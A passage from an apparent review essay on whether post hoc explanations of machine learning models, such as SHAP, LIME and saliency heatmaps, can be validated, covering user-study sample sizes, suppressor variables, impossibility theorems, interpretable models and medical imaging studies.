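Both 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution. The first corresponds to the 5% level, counting differences in either direction, and the second to 80% power. Four arms need about 5,000 judgements in total. Detecting smaller differences takes many more, because the difference is squared in the denominator. Detecting a rise from 72% to 75% takes about 3,400 judgements per arm, and the LIME heatmaps and the random ones in the hotel study also differed by three points.

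"Independent" means, in effect, one judgement per person. Most trials ask each person to judge many cases, but a careful officer tends to be right more often than a careless one, so 20 judgements from one officer provide less information than one judgement from each of 20 officers. If each person judges $m$ cases and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is $\rho$, the researcher has to multiply $n$ by

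$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 20 cases per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Each arm then needs about 3,600 judgements from 180 people, and the whole trial needs about 720 people. Adding more cases per person helps less and less, and at this correlation an arm needs at least 125 people ($1{,}250 \times 0.1$) however many cases each person judges.

Researchers who expect larger effects can justify much smaller samples. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of a conversational assistant that helps people interpret explanations, assumed a "medium" effect and calculated that it needed 318 people, or about 53 in each of six conditions. By the usual convention, a medium effect on a single right-or-wrong judgement would be a rise from 70% to about 90% correct. The two calculations aren't directly comparable, because each participant in that study answered several questions, but they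 show how much the required sample size depends on the effect the researcher expects.

The expert reviews in applied papers involved far fewer people, with two radiologists in the breast density study and three pathologists in the pathology study. These experts also judged the heatmaps rather than using them to make diagnoses, so even a much larger review of this kind would not have shown whether the heatmaps improve diagnosis.

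Suppose that three pathologists had instead diagnosed 100 cases each, half with heatmaps and half without. Comparing each pathologist's results with and without heatmaps removes differences in general skill, so the minimum of 125 people no longer applies. But there would be only 150 judgements per condition. Even if those judgements were independent, the study would have about a 16% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75%, and would need a rise to about 84% to reach the usual 80% power. Three experts therefore can't establish a modest benefit, although they can find an obvious fault in an explanation. The study also wouldn't show whether other pathologists respond to heatmaps in the same way.

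### What reviews of user studies have found

Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 explainable AI papers that include user studies, which suggests that the 128 papers Suh and colleagues found were a large undercount. They conclude that most of the studies are hard to reproduce, don't discuss their limitations, and don't compare explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations. Most also poorly represent the real users and the setting they would work in. Pičulin and colleagues call for higher standards and for AI researchers to give more credit to good user studies.

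User studies are particularly weak at justifying their sample sizes. Peters and Carman examined 220 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022, and 194 of them (88%) gave no reason for their sample size. The reviewers would have accepted even a remark about limited funding or about what earlier studies had done. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, the kind of calculation shown above. Only 11 of the 220 described themselves as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the omission.

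Peters and Carman also report that 68% of the papers drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general. Their rule was strict, since a single broad sentence was enough to count a paper, even if the rest of it was careful. Their finding about who took part may be more serious. The intended users were exclusively lay people in 152 of the studies and exclusively specialists, such as clinicians or lawyers, in just 14.

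Medical studies recruit relevant participants, but in small numbers. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 studies, after excluding 18 whose participants were unsuitable, for example because they had no relevant knowledge. The 82 studies averaged 34.5 participants. The purely quantitative ones had between 3 and 223, and 21 of them had 16 or fewer. Only six of those 21 acknowledged the small sample as a limitation. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* adds that few evaluations by medical practitioners test for statistical significance, which tends to make their conclusions too optimistic.

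Researchers also measure different things in different ways, which makes it hard to combine the results of small studies. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) found 30 different qualities measured across 73 papers. Only 19 of the papers used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. In the healthcare review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that most studies used their own questionnaires and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies and likewise found too little validation, standardisation and documentation.

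Some of this variety is reasonable, because a radiologist and a loan applicant need different things from an explanation. But those different needs don't explain why studies measuring the same thing, such as trust, should each invent their own questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) recommends standard reporting guidelines, since many studies leave out basic facts such as participants' age or familiarity with AI.

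### The objection that people prefer simple explanations to faithful ones

User studies may reward simple, familiar explanations. This is a good objection to asking people which explanation they like, since they would probably prefer the loan officer's false explanation to the true one. It is a weaker objection to testing people on a task, because an officer who believes the false explanation will make wrong predictions about what happens when the postcode changes.

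A task can reveal that an explanation is false only if doing the task well depends on the false part. If everyone in the test files who lives in the postcode also has short employment, and nobody else does, officers can predict the model's output equally well whether the explanation is "postcode 0.3" or "employment 0.3". A decision task can be even worse at detecting false explanations. Suppose officers are right 70% of the time on their own and the model is right 80% of the time. Any explanation that persuades them to follow every output will raise their accuracy to 80%, whether it is true or not. A placebo arm helps detect this, but a false explanation tailored to each applicant may persuade officers better than a placebo does.

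Guo and colleagues accept that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding, and would judge explanations by how much they improve decisions. *The XAI alignment problem* (2023) makes the related argument that explanations should look plausible when the model's decision is good and implausible when it is bad. People could then use that impression to check a decision or detect bias.

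Testing explanations on people doing tasks is a sensible standard for a tool that helps someone decide, but people also want explanations for other reasons. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender had reduced the applicant's job security. The officer might approve the loan because of this explanation, even if that made their repayment predictions less accurate. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the researcher has defined the decision problem wrongly.

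Similarly, a trial that the lender scored only on repayment could favour the explanation that hides the postcode, if that explanation persuades officers to follow an accurate model. To test whether an explanation helps officers detect unfair refusals, the lender would have to ask them which refusals would change if the applicant lived somewhere else, and check their answers against the model.

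## The view that post hoc explanations cannot yet be validated

Deletion tests and trials both assume that researchers know what a good explanation would achieve. Some critics argue that the field has not defined a correct explanation, so nobody can measure how correct one is. Others would not base important decisions on post hoc explanations even with such a definition. They want models that people can interpret directly, or trials showing that the whole system works.

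### An important input that says nothing about the outcome

When a feature attribution method marks an input as important, a doctor will usually conclude that the input has something to do with the disease. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) turn this expectation into a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which allows a method to give an input importance only if the input is statistically associated with the outcome. They report that SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods violate this requirement even when the model is a simple linear formula.

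The violations come from suppressor variables, which carry no information about the outcome but help a model interpret another input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better when it uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a pair of inputs that makes the problem easy to calculate. Let $y$ be 1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for a patient without it, and let $n$ be the effect of age on the blood pressure reading. The model receives

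$$x_1 = y + n \qquad x_2 = n$$

where $x_1$ is the reading and $x_2$ is the age effect. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is perfect, because the age effects cancel and leave $y$. For a patient with $y = 1$ and $n = 2$, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. With reference values of 0, the Shapley values are +3 for blood pressure and −2 for age.

Suppose that $n$ is equally likely to be −2, 0 or 2, whether or not a patient is ill. Age alone then provides no information about who has the disease, yet a doctor could easily read the −2 as evidence that the patient's age counts against it.

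A deletion test won't reveal the problem. If a researcher sets $x_2$ to 0 for every patient, the output has the wrong sign for a third of them, so accuracy falls from 100% to 67% and age looks important. The information is indeed valuable, since 67% is the highest accuracy possible from blood pressure alone. Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness metrics share the limitations of the methods they assess.

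Averaging over matching patients, as one version of SHAP does, doesn't reliably help either. For the patient above, it gives blood pressure all the credit. But for a patient with $y = 1$ and $n = 0$, whose age had no effect on the reading, it gives blood pressure and age 0.5 each.

### True to the model or true to the data

One reply is that +3 and −2 are correct, because the model does subtract $x_2$, and raising $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend such attributions as "true to the model" in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. For a linear model, the attribution to each input is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the input's coefficient and $\mu_i$ is its average. Here the coefficients are 1 and −1 and the averages are 0, which gives +3 and −2. A developer who wants to know which inputs the software needs would correctly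 learn that it needs both.

But real patients don't differ in $x_2$ alone. If the age effect were 0 instead of 2, the reading would be 1 instead of 3, and the output would still be 1. So the −2 correctly describes the formula, even though two patients who differ only in age get the same prediction.

Chen and colleagues think the right kind of Shapley value depends on the application, and they ran an experiment for each kind. In the first, they trained a model on real loans and replaced each applicant's inputs with average values, starting with the input that had the largest Shapley value. Following the values that were true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following those that averaged over matching applicants. The values that were true to the model are therefore clearly better for a refused applicant who wants to get a different decision from the model.

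The second experiment used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time, the matching version found more of the 40 genes. The model tended to use only some genes from each correlated group, but a biologist looking for candidates for the next experiment doesn't care which ones a particular model used.

The two camps mostly disagree about what an explanation is for. Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations, but they object that the inventors of explanation methods rarely state which conclusions a reader may draw. They cite LIME, whose creators suggested that a doctor could decide whether to trust a flu diagnosis by looking at the highlighted symptoms, which works only if those symptoms are related to flu.

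The difference matters in a fairness audit. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that the model might be using sex to predict job performance, or removing the effect of sex from another input so that its output no longer depends on sex. An attribution that is completely faithful to the model can be the same in both cases, so an auditor who acts on it may penalise the fairer model.

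Some methods give the suppressor a score of zero. Pattern, for example, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age in the example. Its drawback is that it scores each input separately. If two inputs are each 1 or −1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither input alone is associated with the outcome, but together they determine it. A method that satisfied the statistical association property would have to rate both as unimportant. The property therefore seems too strict as a general definition of importance, although it's a reasonable warning about how people read attributions.

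In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) concede that measuring the importance of features one at a time is not enough. Their method still considers combinations of features but requires a causal diagram. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the measured blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because it offers another explanation for a high reading. With the causal diagram, the method assigns breakfast no importance. However, an applied team generally can't derive the diagram from data alone and may not know enough to draw it.

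Nobody knows how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concedes that the size of the effect is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. An experiment on photographs suggests that uninformative inputs can be assigned high importance, though apparently for a different reason.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same collection. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark. In the second, half of the pictures of each animal had it, and in the third, none did. The AUC of the networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes, which shows that they used it.

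If the heatmaps showed what the networks had learned, the watermark should have stood out most for those that had learned to use it, but it stood out for all of them. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received, while the version of the training data explained at most 3%. The heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector. Clark and colleagues used the same layer-wise relevance propagation settings that had highlighted a watermark in the well-known horse photographs. That earlier finding still holds because the researchers also edited the pictures, but the heatmap alone now looks like weak evidence for it.

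A heatmap that highlights a watermark may still be partly true to the model, because the watermarks evidently affected the output of networks trained without them. Those networks did slightly worse on pictures with watermarks, with an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90 when half the pictures were marked. Even so, such a heatmap could mislead someone who is using heatmaps to look for shortcuts.

### Theorems about what attributions can reveal

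Even someone who only wants to understand the model may learn less than expected. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its reference output. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of simpler models equal the sum of the attributions for each one.

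Suppose a user has to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near a particular case, such as whether the score rises or falls when debt increases a little. Sensitivity is the chance of choosing the first claim when it is true, and specificity is the chance of choosing the second when that one is true. If the user has only the attribution to go on, then in the worst case

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

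A coin toss also achieves 1. The theorem has two main conditions. The models considered must be flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks are. The reference values must also extend beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

A model with a single input shows why this happens. Suppose the lender's refusal score depends only on debt $D$, measured from 0 to 1, and an applicant has a debt of 0.5. In Model A, the score rises steadily from 0.2 at zero debt to 0.6 at the applicant's debt, and keeps rising. In Model B, it rises from 0.2 at zero debt to 0.8 at a debt of 0.25, then falls to 0.6 at 0.5, and keeps falling. With a reference debt of 0, completeness requires the attribution to be $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$ in both models.

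The applicant asks whether reducing the debt to 0.4 would help. The score would fall to 0.52 under model A and rise to 0.68 under model B. The attribution of 0.4 is correct for both models, but it measures the effect of having no debt at all. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs.

The result doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because a linear model behaves the same way everywhere. Other knowledge about the model's structure can also help. Gradients can still measure the effect of a very small change, and anyone who can run the model can enter a debt of 0.4 and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, and note that repeated runs of the model can then outperform more complicated attribution methods.

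The theorem guarantees only that attributions will fail for some models, not that they are usually useless, and a lender's model might not be one of those. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising, with some justification, because a linear summary can't capture a complicated function. It gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and a more hopeful result for methods that score groups of inputs together.

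*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Exact SHAP values are not informative when the model could be a decision tree of any size, even if the user has any finite number of explanations. They become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. The results cover tabular data such as loan files, and they suggest that a lender should publish some guarantee of its model's simplicity or stability along with the explanation. However, a tree shallow enough for SHAP to be informative may also be shallow enough to read directly.

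*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. If debt and short employment almost always occur together, one training run may produce a model that relies more on debt, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies more on employment. A faithful ranking has to reverse between the two models, so it can't be stable. The lender can still rank the inputs of the one model it uses, but shouldn't present that ranking as a fact about borrowers.

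### Defining the goal before building the method

Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers start with what users need to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method. Researchers would then analyze the method theoretically and test it on data with known answers, leaving properties such as robustness until last. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar case about a wider range of methods and support it with their counts of conference papers and survey of practitioners.

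They identify four gaps: a defined goal for the explanation, a specification of the properties it must have, tests of those properties, and a connection to something people can do. For example, a heatmap may correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found without helping the radiologist decide on a diagnosis or the next step. Moshkovitz and colleagues also criticize scores that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". They would accept a computed score in place of a user study only after someone had shown that it predicts performance on the task in question.

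Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that current methods are too flawed to build a theory on and should be discarded for new ones. They reply that foundations include goals and standards for future methods as well as theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that quick experiments help practitioners now, whereas theory takes years. They agree that experiments help sooner but expect clear principles to save more effort in the long run, which is plausible but hard to prove in advance.

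One objection is that deep learning succeeded through trial and error, with theory lagging behind. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could see their progress because accuracy on shared benchmarks went up, while explanation research has no comparable measure. This seems right, and it explains why another hundred heatmap methods might not settle whether post hoc explanations are valid.

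Their checklist for papers has five items. The last column below applies it to a lender that wants to tell refused applicants what they could change.

| Item | What a paper should provide | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A precise goal for a particular user | Find the smallest feasible change that reverses a refusal |
| Falsifiable claims | A claim that an experiment could refute | Claim that every suggested change reverses the refusal |
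| Faithfulness | A test that matches the stated goal | Make the suggested changes to the files and run the model again |
| Application | A concrete use, rather than "helps trust" | Put the suggestions in refusal letters |
| Evaluation in context | A test with the intended users | Check whether applicants understand the letters and can act on them |

Srinivas (2026), a co-author, admits in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that the team's own papers don't always meet these criteria and that some items won't apply to every paper. The second item, however, may apply to every paper. In it, Srinivas advises authors to consider removing claims that nobody could easily refute. This may be the most useful advice on the list for an applied study, since it is easy to follow and would remove many sentences about what a network "has learned".

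Applied researchers don't have to wait for the field to agree on definitions. The lender's study needs only a definition of its own goal. A team can also reject a bad explanation without a complete theory of what makes one good. If a heatmap stays the same after someone randomises the network's parameters, then under any definition it doesn't describe what the network learned. Haufe and colleagues themselves value benchmarks for ruling methods out. But without agreed definitions, researchers can't call an explanation "valid" without saying what it is valid for.

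### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding the problem of validating post hoc explanations by using models that are understandable by design, such as short rule lists and scoring sheets. Such a model is its own explanation, so no separate explanation could misrepresent it.

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be an understandable model that could replace the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong for one case in ten, the user can't tell whether the current case is one of them. An explanation that gives nearly the same outputs as the model may still use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested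 again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the tool was biased. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

Rudin calls it a myth that complicated models are necessarily more accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns, such as credit records. Greater accuracy is the usual defence of such models. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by reading its models to find faults in the data, then correcting them.

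Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. An attribution such as "postcode contributed 0.3" can be exactly correct as an average contribution without reproducing the model. Her second complaint, that correct explanations often leave out too much, is stronger. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on the same photograph of a dog. Both may accurately show which parts of the photograph the network used, but they don't explain why it classified the photograph as a dog.

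A readable model also needs testing, because people can misread it. The blood pressure model $x_1 - x_2$ is simple, yet people can misinterpret its coefficient for age in the same way as the Shapley value. Haufe and colleagues make this point against the idea that simple models are self-explanatory. The pneumonia rule about asthma was also easy to read, but it took doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthmatics to see what it meant. Readability removes the question of whether the explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show that the model is right, that its patterns are causal, or that a loan officer will use it well.

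Some tasks also have no understandable model to switch to. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer understandable models where they are feasible but write that large language models and many other modern systems have no known understandable version. Rudin believes that designers can make image models partly understandable without losing accuracy. But a lender with a few dozen columns of data cannot easily claim that no such model is available. An applied study that explains a complicated model should at least report how well a simple one would have done.

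### Trials of the whole system

Some writers on medicine would require better evidence that a system works instead of an explanation. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. Many treatments have also failed in trials despite convincing explanations of why they should work. London therefore thinks that demanding explainable models could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose less accurate ones.

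Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of the explanations. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung in a patient with pneumonia, but the region contains many things, and the doctor has to guess which the model responded to. People tend to guess whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend validating models thoroughly in varied groups of patients instead of explaining individual decisions. They still consider explanation methods useful for developers and auditors looking for faults in a model.

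London's demand differs from the demand for user studies of explanations. A hospital could satisfy London with a trial showing that patients did better with a diagnostic system, even if the system gave no explanations. This position is strong where everyone agrees on the outcome and can measure it.

The main reply is that a trial doesn't explain a single decision. Suppose a trial shows that a lending model cuts wrongful refusals from 10% of creditworthy applicants to 5%. That is a good reason to adopt the model, but a refused applicant can't learn from the trial whether their own refusal was wrongful or what to dispute. Günther and colleagues note that many people believe those affected by automated decisions have a right to an explanation. They also cite work that found post hoc explanations insufficient for contesting a decision, so an untested list of SHAP values may not meet the applicant's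 need.

Trials also test a model only under the conditions of the trial, which is why Ghassemi and colleagues ask for varied groups of patients. But no trial can cover every hospital or every future change in equipment, and a model can fail in a new setting, as the COVID-19 networks did on X-rays from Spain.

Trials can also put patients at risk. A randomised trial of the pneumonia networks might have exposed the asthma problem that doctors noticed in a readable rule, but only after some asthmatics had been sent home without the care they needed.

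## Does expert approval show that an explanation is faithful?

Expert approval would be good evidence of faithfulness if experts approved of faithful explanations much more often than unfaithful ones. Researchers could test this directly by showing experts both kinds without saying which is which, then comparing the approval rates. Few seem to have done this, partly because it is hard to know which explanations of a real network are faithful. Most of the relevant experiments test whether convincing heatmaps depend on the network, or whether heatmaps match what experts would have marked. Their results suggest that expert approval or disapproval is only weak evidence of whether an explanation is faithful.

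### The randomisation experiments of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the parameter randomisation test on image classifiers, starting at the output layer and working down. The largest network took 17 steps to randomise completely.

As the network lost what it had learned, the maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed, as they should. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced much the same map of a bird whether or not the network could recognise birds. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

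Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird was still visible after several steps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the ranking included plus and minus signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Someone looking at the picture could easily have missed how much the values had changed.

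Adebayo and colleagues also ran the test on a network trained with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive importance to most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise the digit.

The maps look sensible because much of their structure comes from the image. Several methods roughly multiply the gradient by the input. On a black background the input is zero, so the product is zero, and the shape of the digit appears even if the gradient is random. Adebayo and colleagues identified another cause in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out.

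An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Someone who sees an outlined bird beside the label "bird" may take the outline for the network's reason. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias, but they didn't test for it by measuring how viewers reacted.

Selvaraju and colleagues had measured viewers' reactions to Guided Grad-CAM two years earlier. Viewers identified the class that a map was explaining 61% of the time. When they compared maps from two networks, they rated the network known to be more reliable as clearly more reliable. Guided Grad-CAM also did best of five methods on a test of faithfulness, in which Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of the image and compared the effect on the output with the map. (The rank correlation was only 0.26.)

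The viewers could pick the better network using a method that doesn't depend on what a network has learned, possibly because the two networks had different designs. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can reflect a network's architecture even if it doesn't depend on the parameters. The viewers judged the networks correctly, but this didn't show that the maps revealed what either network had learned.

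### Disputes over how to read the test

A method can pass or fail depending on whether its heatmaps are compared by formula or by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for some methods in the 2018 experiments, the similarity scores distinguished trained networks from randomised ones even though the heatmaps looked nearly the same. Expert approval depends on how heatmaps look to a person, and integrated gradients did badly by that standard.

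A more serious objection is that similar maps before and after randomisation may reflect the photograph more than the method. If a photograph shows a single bird against the sky, a faithful map of a good network should highlight the bird. A map that only traces edges will also highlight the bird, because that's where the edges are.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tried to remove this problem by using images that contained two objects. One network learned to classify the first object and another learned to classify the second, so a good method should highlight different parts of the same image for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, which removes the main reason such checks gave for preferring one to the other. The paper still accepts that a method is useless for explaining a model if its maps don't depend on that model.

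Medical versions of the test also gave conflicting results. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays, using one dataset for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) tested six on X-rays of the arm and hand. Both studies included XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores regions instead of single pixels.

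| Method | Photographs and digits, 2018 | Collapsed lungs, 2020 | Pneumonia, 2020 | Arms and hands, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail | Pass |

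The pass mark probably explains some of the conflict. In Arun and colleagues' test, a method passed if its maps from the trained and randomised networks were less alike than its maps for two random patients. Chest X-rays look rather similar, so maps that mostly trace the image will be similar from patient to patient, which makes the test easier to pass. That could be why guided backpropagation passed.

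Grad-CAM is the only method in the table that passed every time. This is reassuring because many applied studies use it, but the test rules out only the worst failures.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines, 2020 to 2024

The same medical studies compared heatmaps with regions that experts had marked. Arun and colleagues used each pixel's heatmap value to predict whether the pixel lay inside the marked region, and scored these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that the map highlights.

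For collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored between 0.02 and 0.22, while a network trained specifically to outline the abnormality scored 0.40. An "average mask", made by averaging the outlines from earlier patients, scored 0.14, even though it is the same for every patient and uses no information about the classifier. For pneumonia, the average mask scored 0.47 and the best saliency method scored 0.52. XRAI was the only method that beat the average mask on either dataset.

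XRAI, the method that agreed best with the experts, also failed the randomisation test on both datasets because its maps stayed too similar after the network's weights were randomised. For the pneumonia X-rays, two other methods matched the experts' boxes better when Arun and colleagues computed the maps from a randomised network than from the trained one. For two more, training made no significant difference. Agreement with an expert therefore seems unlikely to be good evidence of faithfulness for these methods.

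Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes another comparison, published in 2022 and led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, of seven saliency methods across ten conditions on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference, but its average overlap was 24% lower than the second group's. For lung lesions, which are often small, it was 76% lower.

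The radiologists were also an imperfect standard. Even for an enlarged heart, where they agreed most, the average intersection over union between the two groups was only 0.72. Grad-CAM also beat the second group on two conditions. A low overlap can therefore partly reflect disagreement among radiologists about where an abnormality ends.

The most useful result for judging faithfulness concerns medical devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The classifier detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but the heatmaps overlapped with them poorly, with a score of 0.16. The classifier may have recognised patients with devices from something else in the X-ray, in which case the heatmaps may have been right. Or it may have used the devices, and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong area. Saporta's team acknowledges that its overlap scores can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

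The same caution applies to the musculoskeletal study. Venkatesh and colleagues found that the six methods scored between 0.44 and 0.59 for locating abnormalities such as fractures and arthritis, while radiologists averaged 0.82. Five of the six passed the randomisation test, but the paper's title calls the maps "not trustworthy" because no method also met the other three criteria, which were accurate localisation, similar maps from separately trained networks, and similar maps from networks of different designs.

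A faithful method could fail all three. Its heatmap would miss the fracture if the network relied on something else, as the older horse classifier relied on a source tag. If two networks rely on different evidence, their faithful maps should differ, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that nothing requires explanations to match across models. These studies give good reasons not to use heatmaps to find a fracture or a collapsed lung, and Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate the abnormality instead. The studies provide much less evidence about whether the heatmaps show what the classifiers relied on.

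### Imaging studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has started to measure the two properties separately. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) compared an ordinary tumour classifier with one whose training included an extra step meant to improve its explanations. It scored their Grad-CAM maps against tumour outlines, and separately with insertion, deletion and a related removal test. The paper warns against treating better agreement with the outlines as better faithfulness.

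Its results for pituitary tumours combine high accuracy with poor localisation. Both versions classified more than 94% of these tumours correctly, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time, and less than 6% of the heat was inside it. The paper rightly doesn't conclude that the networks used something other than the tumour. Pituitary tumours can be small compared with a Grad-CAM cell, so the coarse grid may explain some of the mismatch.

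Experts sometimes reject heatmaps. In 2025, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* had a blinded radiologist rate 150 randomly selected saliency maps for an older type of network. The radiologist judged that 37 maps highlighted a slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to its core. The review was properly designed, and the maps failed it. But the network may really have been responding to slices without the lesion, so the result is a reason to investigate both the network and the maps.

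In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) set out to test whether Grad-CAM is faithful on lung CT scans. The paper defines three measures for five networks: overlap with the tumour, the fall in the model's score after masking the highlighted area, and consistency between training runs. The fall in score would have been direct evidence of faithfulness, but the paper reports no values for any of the three measures. Its conclusions come from looking at the heatmaps for ten images.

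The conclusions also conflict. According to the abstract, Grad-CAM works well for most of the convolutional networks and much worse for the vision transformer, but the results section describes the transformer's heatmaps as the most precise and those of several convolutional networks as diffuse or misplaced. Panboonyuen also suspects that one network uses a shortcut because its heatmaps highlight the edges of the image, but doesn't test this by changing the edges. The paper's general warning is reasonable, but the paper adds almost no evidence about whether Grad-CAM is faithful.

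Two other studies from 2026 drew opposite conclusions from plausible heatmaps. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* found that Grad-CAM, a variant of it and an occlusion test all highlighted sensible anatomy, and took this as confirmation that the model had learned about fractures rather than shortcuts. The occlusion test provides some evidence, because it covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. It can show that the model relies on the wrist, for example, but not whether the model responds to a fracture there or to a splint.

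*An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* is more careful about similar images. It says that anatomical plausibility does not establish that the model relies on clinically meaningful features, since the heatmap could be highlighting normal anatomy or image artefacts. Many applied studies could include the same one-sentence caveat.

### What experts respond to when they rate an explanation

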